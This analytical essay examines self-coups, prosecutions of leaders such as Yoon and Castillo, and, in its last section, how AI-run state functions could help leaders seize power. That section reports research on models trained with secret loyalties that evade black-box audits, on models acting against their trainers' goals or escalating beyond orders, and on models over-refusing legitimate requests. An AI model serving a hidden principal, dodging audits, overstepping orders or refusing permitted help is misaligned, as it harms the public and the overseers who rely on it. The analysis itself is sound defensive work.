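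Recognition mattered in The Gambia because ECOWAS backed it with troops. Venezuela's Juan Guaidó had wide recognition but no army. Mexico's president still treated Castillo as Peru's lawful leader after Congress removed him in 2022, but this had no effect in Peru. ECOWAS also had unusual advantages. Senegal surrounds The Gambia on land, the Gambian army was tiny, and an election had produced a clear winner. None of these conditions existed when Saied closed Tunisia's parliament.

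Private warnings to commanders can work earlier, but they are the hardest form of pressure to assess. Grewal writes that American pressure reportedly convinced Brazil's generals not to help Bolsonaro stay in power in 2022. But Brazil also fits his theory that politicised armies refuse more readily, so the pressure and the army's politicisation could both have contributed. American officials had reason to exaggerate their influence afterwards, and the generals had reason to say that they needed no persuading. Such a warning takes little effort and leaves commanders free to refuse without appearing to obey a foreign power, so it is worth giving even if nobody can measure its effect.

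Yoon's allies had no such opportunity. GIGA reports that the US National Security Council was not told in advance, even though American troops are stationed in South Korea and Seoul traditionally consults Washington on major policy changes. It calls the international response muted. The Biden and Trump administrations expressed confidence in South Korea's institutions, Japan's prime minister postponed a visit, and the EU said it was monitoring events. China had its own reason to be cautious, because Yoon's supporters were accusing his opponents of being pro-Chinese.

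The day after Yoon declared martial law, US Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said publicly that Yoon had badly misjudged the situation, and the United States and South Korea postponed talks on nuclear planning. By then the Assembly had already voted to lift martial law. Foreign governments could have influenced the outcome only by warning South Korean officers beforehand, and Yoon's secrecy prevented that.

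Rules against sudden seizures may also have encouraged slower ones. Cameron and Jaramillo argue that Fujimori's method was weak because it was so plainly unconstitutional, which made other leaders less likely to copy it. Hugo Chávez, elected president of Venezuela in 1998, instead promised a new constitution in his campaign and won a referendum on calling an assembly to write it. Foreign governments found this much harder to condemn, although it gave him many of the same powers. Resolution 1080 was written for sudden or irregular interruptions, and Chávez's takeover was gradual and mostly followed votes.

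## Trials and punishment

Courts have rarely punished leaders for self-coups. Of the 13 leaders in the main cases, only Bordaberry, Castillo and Yoon have criminal convictions for the seizure of power itself, and Castillo and Yoon have appeals pending. The table also includes Fujimori's ministers and the two Russians who led parliament's resistance to Yeltsin.

| Defendant | Charge | Sentence | Time from act to verdict | Time served |
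|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdinand Marcos | Racketeering, in the United States | None, died before trial | – | None |
| Juan María Bordaberry | Attack on the constitution, killings, disappearances | 30 years | More than 36 years | Mostly house arrest, until his death |
| Alberto Fujimori | Murder, kidnapping, corruption | 25 years (the longest of several) | 17 years | About 15 years, then a pardon |
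| Ten of Fujimori's ministers | Rebellion | Ten years for one, four years suspended for nine | 15 years | The nine stayed free |
| Jorge Serrano | Guatemalan charges, never tried | None | – | None, asylum in Panama |
| Alexander Rutskoy and Ruslan Khasbulatov | Organising mass disorder | None, amnesty | – | Under five months |
| Pedro Castillo | Conspiracy to commit rebellion | 11 years and 5 months | Almost 3 years | In custody since the day of the act |
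| Yoon Suk Yeol | Leading an insurrection | Life | 443 days | In custody, appeal pending |

### Fujimori, Bordaberry and the exiles

Fujimori spent more time in prison than any other leader in the table, but no court tried him for closing Congress. Chile extradited him in 2007 on charges that did not include it. In April 2009 Peru's Supreme Court sentenced him to 25 years, mainly for the murder of 25 people by an army death squad. The verdict also covered one crime from the self-coup, the kidnapping of the journalist Gustavo Gorriti, whom soldiers seized within hours of Fujimori's television address. His other convictions, for an illegal search, embezzlement, bribery and phone-tapping, were unrelated to the events of that night.

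The people convicted of Peru's 1992 self-coup were Alberto Fujimori's ministers. In November 2007 the Supreme Court found ten of them guilty of rebellion. It sentenced Juan Briones, the interior minister, to ten years in prison and gave the other nine suspended sentences.

President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski pardoned Fujimori in December 2017, officially on health grounds. Three days earlier, Fujimori's son and several other legislators had helped Kuczynski survive an impeachment vote. The Supreme Court annulled the pardon in 2018 and Fujimori returned to prison, but the Constitutional Tribunal later restored it. He left prison in December 2023 and died nine months later.

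Bordaberry could be tried because Uruguay's 1986 amnesty protected soldiers and police but not civilians. He was 81 when a judge sentenced him in 2010, and he died the following year. Marcos and Serrano escaped trial by leaving their countries. Marcos died in Hawaii in 1989, a year after his indictment in the United States, and Panama refused to extradite Serrano.

### The Russian amnesty

In Russia, Yeltsin broke the constitution but did not go to jail. Police held his defeated opponents, Rutskoy and Khasbulatov, from 4 October 1993. On 23 February 1994 the new lower house voted for an amnesty that covered them and the organisers of the failed 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Yeltsin tried to block it, but the prosecutor general released the prisoners on 26 February and resigned.

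The amnesty removed one possible cause of further fighting, but it also ended the prospect of a trial that might have established who was responsible for the deaths in Moscow. In 1999, 263 deputies voted to impeach Yeltsin over the events of 1993, 37 short of the number needed. He resigned at the end of that year, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, immediately gave him immunity from prosecution.

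### Castillo's conviction

Prosecutors charged Castillo with rebellion and sought a 34-year prison sentence, according to Infobae's *PJ exige a Fiscalía Suprema explicar por qué no acusó* (2026). Peru's penal code defines rebellion as taking up arms, which nobody had done. In September 2025, the judges added conspiracy to commit rebellion as an alternative charge, although the prosecutor had dropped it. They convicted him of conspiracy on 27 November, according to Diario Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado*.

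Betssy Chávez, Castillo's last prime minister, and Willy Huerta, his interior minister, received the same sentence as he did. Castillo's adviser Aníbal Torres got about six and a half years, and the court acquitted three police officers. Only Castillo is in prison. Chávez has asylum in Mexico, while Huerta and Torres are free until their appeals end.

The switch of charges could now overturn Castillo's conviction. On 22 October 2026, appeal judges asked prosecutors to explain when and why they had abandoned the conspiracy charge. La República's *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena al expresidente Castillo* (2026) cites unnamed court sources who expect the judges to annul the conviction and order a new trial. This is unconfirmed, and the court had set no hearing date by mid-November. An annulment would not free Castillo immediately, because his detention in a separate corruption case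 runs until 8 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Corte Suprema admite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra su condena* (2026).

Peru's government, now led by Fujimori's daughter Keiko, has ruled out pardoning Castillo. But her justice minister, Ernesto Álvarez, said a later government might decide that Castillo did not deserve many years in prison for such a badly run coup, according to Infobae's *Keiko Fujimori no indultará a Pedro Castillo* (2026).

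### Why martial law can be an insurrection

Under South Korean law, insurrection requires an intent to subvert the constitutional order and a "riot", meaning the collective use of force. It is one of the few crimes for which prosecutors can charge a sitting president. Yoon argued that declaring martial law could not be a crime because the constitution gives the president that power.

The Seoul Central District Court accepted that only the president can declare martial law. But in its ruling of 19 February 2026, it held that using armed force to paralyse the Assembly goes beyond any act of state, The Asia Business Daily reports. The judges reasoned that even in a lawful emergency, a president may not take away the Assembly's authority or the essential powers of the executive and the courts. A president who declares martial law to do so can therefore commit insurrection while appearing to use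 a constitutional power.

Under this reasoning, a court examines the president's aim and doesn't have to decide how serious a crisis was. Yoon had complained of impeachments and budget cuts, but the judges treated these as motives that could not make his aim lawful. "One cannot steal a candle simply because one intends to read the Bible," they wrote, as quoted by The Dong-A Ilbo. They found that the proclamation, the blockade, the arrest teams and the raid on the election commission together constituted the "riot," and called sending troops to the Assembly the core of the case.

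Officers can apply this rule more easily than one that depends on whether an emergency is real. A colonel at his base cannot judge how much influence North Korea has over the opposition, but he can see that he has been ordered to keep lawmakers out of their chamber.

### Why the court chose life imprisonment

Under South Korean law, the only penalties for leading an insurrection are death and life imprisonment, and prosecutors asked for death. The judges held Yoon's lack of remorse, his absences from court and the damage to society against him, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026). They treated his age, 65, his clean record and the poor planning that led to failure as mitigating factors.

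Woo Won-shik, then the Assembly's speaker, objected that failure had become a mitigating factor. In The Straits Times' *South Korea ruling party claims ex-President Yoon's life sentence falls short*, he said that the attempt had failed because the Assembly and the public resisted it. He is right that Yoon deserves no credit for other people's resistance. The judges' other reason for leniency, Yoon's order that troops carry no live ammunition, is easier to defend, because rewarding such an order gives future leaders some reason to avoid killing people. Rewarding poor planning makes little sense because it has no such benefit.

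The choice between a death sentence and life imprisonment matters less in practice than the debate over it suggests. South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997, and its courts last imposed a death sentence in 2016, according to Cyprus Mail's *S Korea's ex-president Yoon jailed for life over insurrection* (2026). Prisoners serving life can usually apply for parole after 20 years.

A pardon could free Yoon much sooner. A court sentenced the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan to death in 1996 for leading an insurrection, and an appeals court reduced the sentence to life. President Kim Young-sam pardoned him in December 1997, about two years after his arrest. Cho Kuk, who leads a small liberal party, has proposed banning pardons for insurrection or requiring the Assembly's consent. Requiring consent would be a weaker safeguard than a ban, since a president whose party held a majority could get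 it easily.

### The position on 4 December 2026

Yoon's life sentence is not final. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The Supreme Court already called his declaration of martial law unconstitutional and illegal in its 19 November ruling on Han Duck-soo (Anews, *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence*, 2026). Yoon's claim that he acted lawfully therefore has little chance of succeeding.

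Yoon's seven-year sentence for obstruction became final on 9 July. He received it for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying and then destroying the proclamation, and using his guards to resist arrest, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

On 4 December, the Seoul High Court cut Yoon's sentence for the drone flights over Pyongyang from 30 years to 23. The court treated aiding the enemy and abuse of power as one offence, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. It also ruled that aiding the enemy requires actual harm to military interests, whereas the lower court had accepted a risk of harm, according to Shin and Lee's *Court cuts Yoon's sentence to 23 years*. Yoon's lawyers say they will appeal to the Supreme Court.

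Courts have also sentenced his ministers and commanders. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports the commanders' sentences, and ARY News' *South Korea ex-minister gets 25 years for role in martial law disaster* (2026) reports the interior minister's.

| Official | Post | Latest sentence | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years, under appeal | Prosecutors now seek life |
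| Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | 15 years, partly overturned | 23 years at trial |
| Park Sung-jae | Justice minister | 9 years | 25 years at trial |
| Lee Sang-min | Interior minister | 9 years (as of June 2026) | – |
| Yeo In-hyung | Defence Counterintelligence Command | 18 years | Prosecutors sought 30 |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital Defence Command | 15 years | Prosecutors sought 30 |
| Moon Sang-ho | Defence Intelligence Command | 12 years | Prosecutors sought 20 |
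| Park An-su | Martial law commander | 10 years | Prosecutors sought 25 |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Special forces | 9 years | Prosecutors sought 20 |

Kim Yong-hyun also received 23 years in the drone case and three years for revealing military secrets. Yeo received ten years in the drone case. The five commanders' combined sentences were about half of what prosecutors had asked for.

### Does the threat of prison deter leaders?

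The argument for deterrence assumes that a leader who seizes power illegally is likely to be punished, knows this, and cares more about avoiding punishment than about staying in power. It also assumes that the threat of punishment won't push him towards a seizure he would otherwise not have attempted.

Of the five leaders in the main cases whose self-coups succeeded, only Bordaberry and Fujimori ever faced a court at home, and only after losing power. Park Chung-hee's intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979. Saied is still president, and has imprisoned opponents. A leader who stages a self-coup in his fifties may not worry much about a trial in his seventies or eighties.

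Failure has not reliably led to prison either. Of the eight leaders who failed, only Castillo and Yoon have been convicted over their attempts. Serrano and Jammeh went into exile, and Wahid never stood trial. Gutiérrez spent a few months in jail before a judge dropped his case. Bukele remained president. Prosecutors dropped the federal case against Trump after he won the 2024 election, and on his first day back in office he granted clemency to about 1,500 people over the Capitol attack.

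Both convictions date from roughly the past 13 months, so the pattern may be changing. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court also sentenced Jair Bolsonaro to more than 27 years for plotting to stay in power, although the plot never became an attempt.

The chance of punishment can matter as much as the length of the sentence. Of the 100 hypothetical leaders discussed earlier, 40 would attempt a self-coup if every failure led to prison. If only one failure in four did, as in these eight cases, and failure carried no other penalty, 73 would try. Harsher sentences could in theory make up the difference, but a country that already imposes life imprisonment has little room to increase them.

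Yoon's case challenges the second assumption, that leaders know the risk of punishment and take it seriously. He had been prosecutor general in a country that had convicted two former presidents of insurrection, yet he still declared martial law. He may have expected to succeed, or remembered that both men were pardoned. His case doesn't show that the threat of punishment never works, since self-coups that it prevents go unrecorded. But it suggests that the threat is least effective against leaders who believe they are in the right, as Yoon still says he was.

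### When fear of prison makes leaders hold on

Jammeh's case is the best evidence that the threat of prosecution can backfire. He turned against the election result shortly after a senior member of the winning coalition said publicly that he would be prosecuted within a year. He may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that the threat influenced him.

Castillo was also under investigation when he tried to close Congress, and his decree would have "reorganised" the judges and prosecutors handling his cases. Yoon's motive is less clear. His wife, Kim Keon Hee, was facing allegations over share manipulation and gifts, and is now serving four years over them. But the district court mainly blamed his fixation on the idea that the opposition could neutralise him.

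Fear of prosecution for earlier crimes can encourage a leader to attempt a self-coup. The threat of prosecution for the self-coup itself should deter him, but once he has acted, it also gives him a reason to fight on. Yoon, for example, resisted arrest for weeks. Exile avoids this problem and got Marcos, Serrano and Jammeh out of their countries quickly, but it also shows later leaders that they may be able to escape trial. A country can hardly stop investigating corruption because a suspected leader might close parliament, but it can expect the danger to be greatest when he is about to lose office and its immunity.

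### Why subordinates may be easier to deter

An officer or minister who risks nine years in prison by helping to carry out a self-coup has less to gain than the leader, since he might get a promotion while the leader keeps the presidency. He can also back out more easily, by stalling or claiming to be ill, and he is less likely to find a foreign government willing to shelter him.

A South Korean high court found that Park Sung-jae, then the justice minister, played a key role in the insurrection by telling the official in charge of exit bans to report for work and asking how much room the prisons had. It overturned only other convictions, including one for abuse of power based on the same instructions, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026). The judges inferred from his legal career that he must have known martial law was unconstitutional.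 Experienced officials will therefore find it hard to plead ignorance, even about orders that look like routine administration.

Officials who do nothing run much less legal risk than those who help. The trial court held that Han Duck-soo, as the second-highest official, had a duty to stop Yoon and could be punished for not doing so. The appeals court rejected that, and the Supreme Court has since also overturned his conviction over the cabinet meeting, though it said that some of his later conduct might show criminal intent. A minister can conclude that he may keep silent but must not help. That is a reasonable safeguard, because a leader who needs signatures, prison places and troops cannot get them from people who only keep silent.

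Subordinates, like leaders, risk prosecution only if the self-coup fails. Peru's record before Castillo would not have deterred many ministers, since nine of the ten convicted in 2007 never went to prison. Any deterrent effect of the Korean sentences will depend on whether they survive appeal and whether a later president pardons those convicted.

The threat of punishment can also push people who have already obeyed an illegal order to keep going. A commander who has sent troops to parliament may decide that only victory will keep him out of prison. Courts can reduce this risk by treating those who turn back early much more leniently than those who carry on. Kwak, who told lawmakers within days about the order to drag them out, got the shortest term of the five commanders. If the judges were rewarding his candour, a sentence one year shorter than Park An-su's is a small incentive for the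 next general in his position.

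## Which obstacles AI-run state functions could weaken

If AI systems did more of the work that soldiers and officials do now, a leader planning a self-coup would need fewer people who could refuse, stall or resign. The threat of prison could also become a weaker obstacle, because it can deter ministers and officers but not software.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They also discuss coups by generals and by the heads of AI companies. Their case about sitting leaders rests on four premises:

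1. Seizing power has always required many people's cooperation.
2. Some attempts failed because enough of those people refused.
3. AI systems could do those people's work.
4. The systems would carry out orders that people would have refused.

If all four hold, a leader could close a parliament with very little human help. The authors say this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, able to outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber attack. It also depends on governments and armies using such systems widely.

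*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself prove that people will permanently lose control. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss also has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. In a self-coup, those means are the veto points.

### Most self-coups already succeed

A leader needs fewer active supporters to seize power than one might expect. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening. Most of the South Korean state only had to stay passive on the night of Yoon's declaration. But governing the next day requires clerks, judges and police officers to keep working. AI systems could reduce both the number of people who must help seize power and the number who must keep working afterward.

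A stronger objection is that about four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed without AI. Only eight or nine have failed since 1945, so there are few failures for AI to turn into successes.

That reasoning leaves out the leaders who never try. Of the 100 hypothetical leaders discussed earlier, 40 attempt a self-coup and 32 succeed. If AI systems halved every leader's chance of failure, a leader with a 20% chance of success would then have a 60% chance, just enough to make an attempt worthwhile. Eighty leaders would try and 64 would succeed. The number of successful self-coups would double, while the success rate would stay at 80%.

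These figures are invented, but the effect runs in the same direction whenever leaders weigh their chances. A stable success rate would therefore be poor evidence that AI had made no difference.

### Where governments use AI now

The best public record of AI in government comes from a lawsuit between the United States and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. By January 2026 the rules for military use allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive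 cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

Civilian uses elsewhere are more modest. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a court in Shenzhen, China, where an AI system helps judges draft opinions and manage trials, and a UK Home Office pilot that used AI to draft and summarise information about the countries asylum seekers come from.

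Most of this work is drafting, summarising and analysing, which would make up much of what a ministry contributes to a self-coup but little of what soldiers contribute. AI can therefore already do some of the ministry's work, but the idea that it could do the soldiers' work is still mostly a forecast.

### The chain of ten, with six links automated

In the earlier example, ten officials decide independently and each complies with probability 0.8, so all ten comply about 11% of the time. If AI systems that always obey fill six of the ten posts, only four people can refuse, and the chance of full compliance rises to about 41% (0.8⁴).

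| Who fills the ten posts | Chance that all ten carry out the order |
|---|---|
| Ten people, each deciding alone | 11% |
| Four people deciding alone, six systems that always obey | 41% |
| Four people deciding alone, six systems that share one model | 33% |
| Four people deciding alone, six systems with unrelated models | 11% |
| Ten people watching one another | 67% |
| Four people watching one another, six systems that always obey | 75% |

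For cases where the six systems might refuse, the table assumes that each model has an 80% chance of carrying out the order. If all six run the same model, they obey or refuse together. If they run unrelated models, a single refusal can stop the order, and the leader is no better off than he was with ten people.

Automation helps the leader much less when officials already follow one another's example, adding eight percentage points compared with 30 when they decide alone. It removes most resistance where officials would have used their own judgment.

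A leader who needs only four people can also choose them more carefully. If he found four who were each 95% likely to comply, the chance that all of them would comply would be 81%, compared with 60% if he needed ten such people.

### The veto points one by one

| Veto point | A human decision that mattered | What software could take over | What would stay human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Special forces in Seoul held back from removing lawmakers | Surveillance, locating people, controlling armed robots if armies deploy them | Arrests and clearing buildings, until robots can do them |
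| Officials | Guatemala's electoral board refused to organise Serrano's elections | Drafting orders, paying staff, running public services | Ministers' signatures and the decision to install the software |
| Courts | Guatemala's Constitutional Court voided Serrano's decree the same day | Drafting opinions, managing cases | The ruling |
| Legislature | 190 members voted to end martial law in Seoul | Alerts, remote sessions, checking votes | The vote |
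| Public | Citizens in Seoul helped to delay the troops | Strikers' jobs, propaganda, monitoring of protest | Protesting, striking and voting |
| Foreign governments | West African states sent troops to The Gambia | Analysis of events | Recognition, aid, sanctions and force |

**Officials** are the most exposed to replacement by AI, because so much of their work is already text and data. Many officials in the cases above resisted by waiting, as the head of South Korea's fire service did. An AI system wouldn't wait for a clearer order unless its designers had told it to.

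AI could also make plans for a self-coup easier to keep secret. A leader who used software to do the staff work would face less risk of a leak than Yoon did, unless the software kept records that other people could read.

Forethought is particularly worried about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. But its main example of an executive coup is a slow incumbent takeover that ends in a self-coup. The president uses superior AI to win elections by landslides and prosecute opponents selectively, and dissolves the legislature only when hardly anyone can still object. Cheap AI labour may help this kind of leader most, since governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully.

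**Soldiers and police** would probably be harder to replace. Forethought's military scenarios require robots and drones that can fully take over from human soldiers. Losing human soldiers would be serious, because their reluctance to hurt civilians gave the Assembly in Seoul time to vote. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly says that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether military AI could permit the disobedience that people showed. It also suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control.

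Software alone could remove one of the police's chances to block a self-coup, by locating the people on an arrest list like Yoon's without a police chief's cooperation. Officers would still have to make the arrests.

**Courts and legislatures** are much less directly exposed. An AI system can draft an opinion, but the draft has no authority until a judge adopts it. However, courts and legislatures depend on other people to carry out their decisions. Guatemala's judges needed commanders to accept their ruling, and the vote in Seoul worked because soldiers could obey it by leaving. If AI systems that only the president controlled had guarded the gates, no one would have been there to carry out either decision.

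**The public** could lose some of its power to make a country ungovernable. Forethought argues that AI workers could replace strikers, and that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as oil states do. Strikes are already a weak safeguard, as Uruguay's failed general strike showed. But in Tunisia, Saied needed unions and professional associations to hold back from opposing him in his first weeks, and automation would have made their choice less important.

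**Foreign governments** would still decide for themselves how to respond, though threats to cut aid would matter less to a leader with a large income from AI. They might also gain a new means of pressure, because a president whose ministries run on a foreign company's models depends on that company and its government.

### Would the systems obey?

In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and warned that the government might otherwise compel it under the Defense Production Act. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to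 stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the department's exclusion of the company under a different law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

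The dispute was over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would both be useful to a leader attempting a self-coup. It also shows how weak a supplier's veto is. Anthropic's limits exist only in a contract, and the company cannot enforce them technically or directly see how the department uses Claude. The same lack of access helped Anthropic in California, because the company could not sabotage a system already in use. A supplier that could switch off its model during a self-coup could also do so during a war.

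The government worried that Claude would refuse. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The court found it reasonable to fear loss of life if the model refused during active operations. The district court's order shows that the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic helped fix the problem. Even so, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

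AI systems can also do more than anyone asked. The district court found it undisputed that models like Claude can act against the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they work with little supervision. One of Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A leader who gave a limited order could therefore get a refusal, or an escalation he had not ordered. Either would make AI less dependable for him than the fourth premise suggests.

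Tests of whether AI models refuse illegal orders are encouraging only for blatant ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts that sought violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them. But the paper calls these refusals fragile and says they may not last in long exchanges or when a system works with more autonomy. Orders in a self-coup are also rarely so obvious. South Korea's justice minister, for example, asked how much room the prisons had, which would be a routine question on most days.

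Instructions can also change a model's attitude to authority. Samway and colleagues asked eleven models, in eight languages, about 144 invented cases in which a government restricts people's rights. Telling a model to act as a staunch defender of government authority substantially raised its approval of the restrictions. The models also accepted restrictions more readily in a natural disaster than during civil unrest or in normal times. That is mildly reassuring because leaders cite unrest more often than disasters, but Saied froze Tunisia's parliament during a deadly wave of Covid-19. The scores are rough, because two human raters who checked a sample gave the same score only 56% of the time.

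The tests measured answers to questions, and a government could train or instruct its own systems differently, so the fourth premise is a prediction about who will write the instructions. Forethought expects public pressure to make official systems follow the law, but thinks a head of state could push for them to put his orders first, especially in a crisis.

### How AI could help the defenders

The legislators who defeated Yoon's self-coup needed to hear the news, reach the chamber and prove that they had voted. AI could help with all of this. It could compare a decree with the constitution within minutes and send the relevant clause to every legislator and military commander. It could also help verify who attended an online session like the one Tunisia's parliament held in 2022.

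AI could also make a vote take effect sooner than it did in Seoul. A system that controlled access to the building could have stopped enforcing the blockade as soon as the vote passed, but only if its designers had built in that rule beforehand and nobody loyal to the president could change it.

Current models might be less useful to people who have to break a ruler's rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of models from seven families on 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. Some of the rules were fair, and others were unjust, badly applied or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. The models gave usable help with only 32.9% of the requests concerning an illegitimate authority. Those requests included one from a journalist living under censorship.

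The models often identified the problem with a rule but still refused to help, and more than half of their refusals discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. Making models more willing to help would not be enough to solve this. xAI's Grok-4 helped with 58% of requests to evade bad rules, but also with about a third of requests to evade fair ones.

These results apply more to protesters and journalists than to legislators. The researchers excluded requests for lawful remedies, such as drafting a complaint or finding a lawyer, so a model that won't help someone dodge a censor might still help a member of parliament draft a motion. The tests also predate the newest models. But many of the people who helped in Seoul, including the lawmakers who climbed the fence, were breaking a rule at the time.

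Defenders also need access to AI that the president doesn't control. Forethought recommends that AI companies give legislators of all major parties, auditors and other independent groups the same strategic tools that a head of state has. This would reduce a leader's advantage in planning, but it would do less to counter force, because a legislature has no troops.

A leader could also use AI to make his victory look certain. In one Forethought scenario, officers all rely on the same AI adviser and hear from it that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The public resignations in Lima in 2022 made Pedro Castillo's victory look less certain, but resignations can have that effect only if soldiers and officials have more than one source of information.

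### The proposed safeguards

Forethought mainly proposes rules against unlawful use, several suppliers, audits for hidden loyalties and approval by more than one person. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that they could still prevent some attempts, because some leaders would never plan to seize power but might take an easy chance to do so.

All of these have to be in place early. Today a minister can refuse on the night of the decree. Once software does the ministry's work, the refusal has to come when the government buys and configures the system. Such purchases are public far more often than the orders for a self-coup are, but few people watch them for signs of one.

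An AI system that follows the law would have refused unlawful orders to help block the Assembly in Seoul, if it had recognised what was happening. Narrow rules seem more promising than requiring a system to judge whether each order is legal. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. A ban on acting against an elected legislature would be similarly clear.

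The US government objected to such limits in Anthropic's case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the appeals court treated a supplier's restrictions as a possible supply-chain risk even if the supplier had no hostile intent. By that reasoning, a department could exclude a model because it might refuse orders, including unlawful ones. Forethought relies on governments being unable to change a supplier's terms on their own. They can't, but the US government punished Anthropic instead and said it had other suppliers to choose from.

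The table of ten posts shows the benefit of using several AI suppliers. Six unrelated models give six chances of refusal, while six systems that share one model could all fail together. The models that Pattison and colleagues tested did differ, helping with between 7.7% and 58% of the requests to evade bad rules. But having several suppliers also lets a leader choose the most obedient one. The safeguard works only if he needs several systems to agree at once. If he can replace any one of them with another, competition may favour the least scrupulous supplier.

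**Audits for hidden loyalties.** Someone could train a model to secretly serve one person. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends audits to detect this. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested such audits on models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a secret loyalty. Auditors who could only question the models rarely found the loyalty, even when they knew whom the models served. Checking the training data reliably revealed the examples used to plant the loyalty, so auditors need access to that data.

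These audits are more useful against the head of an AI company or a foreign spy than against a president. A sitting leader can openly ask for systems that obey the commander-in-chief, so an auditor would find nothing hidden. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, then acting US attorney general, saying in April that military control belongs to the president and his department, "not a tech company". This is a normal view of civilian control of the army, but a president could also use it to justify removing a model's ability to refuse him.

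**Human approval.** South Korea required signatures for martial law, but this did not stop the police from acting in 2024. Software could enforce such a requirement by not running until the right people had approved. The ministers who sat silently around Yoon would then have blocked him by not approving. That would improve on the present system, in which silence usually helps the leader.

The approvers have to be hard to replace, however. A president who can dismiss a defence minister at midnight and appoint another can obtain any signature that depends on that post. Forethought proposes spreading approval across several senior officers, with a possible veto for a court. Armies will object that this is too slow in war, but the objection is much weaker for operations inside the country, where an hour's delay rarely does as much harm as an illegal seizure of power.

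Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation, and systems that alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. Both would give defenders the early warning that South Korea's lawmakers lacked. But an alert can be false, and whoever holds the switch can disarm the state. Each therefore creates a new office that a leader would want to control.

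### Who decides that an order is unlawful?

Almost every leader in the main cases claimed to be acting within the law or in the nation's interest. So a rule that AI systems must refuse unlawful orders requires someone to decide which orders are unlawful. The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves that decision mostly to the government's own lawyers.

Forethought examines three ways AI systems could interpret the rules they operate under and finds problems with each. The systems could follow what the drafters intended, but this would give too much power to the drafters, whose real intentions nobody else can see. They could follow the judgment of a court or committee, but that body could stage a coup itself. Or they could interpret the text themselves, but a clever lawyer might find a loophole.

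Two past self-coups support the worry about committees. Venezuela's attorney general objected when the Supreme Tribunal took over the National Assembly's powers, but an AI system built to defer to the country's highest court would have accepted the ruling. Such a system would also have obeyed Marcos after the Philippine Supreme Court let his constitution stand.

Loopholes are just as common, as Saied's reasons for dissolving Tunisia's parliament showed. Forethought considers a variant in which AI systems predict what a court would say if its judges were sane and acting in good faith. This would handle a case like Venezuela's, but Forethought acknowledges that nobody has defined good faith precisely enough to build it into an AI system. Its firmest recommendation is to test systems on a huge number of odd and contested cases before anyone relies on them. The self-coups since 1972 would be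 good first test cases.

AI systems could also be built to stop using force inside the country whenever the president, the legislature and the highest court disagree about who is in charge. This would protect a parliament from AI systems that had replaced soldiers, but it would not be neutral, because the same rule would have helped the crowd in the Capitol on 6 January 2021, as the National Guard's delay did.

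The rule would need an exception that lets a legislature ask for protection. South Korea's amended Martial Law Act comes close, because it lets troops into the legislature only with the speaker's approval. An AI system could check for that approval without deciding whether the emergency is real or who is right about the budget. But relying on the speaker's approval would also make the speaker, already one of the first targets of Yoon's arrest teams, the first person a leader has to control.
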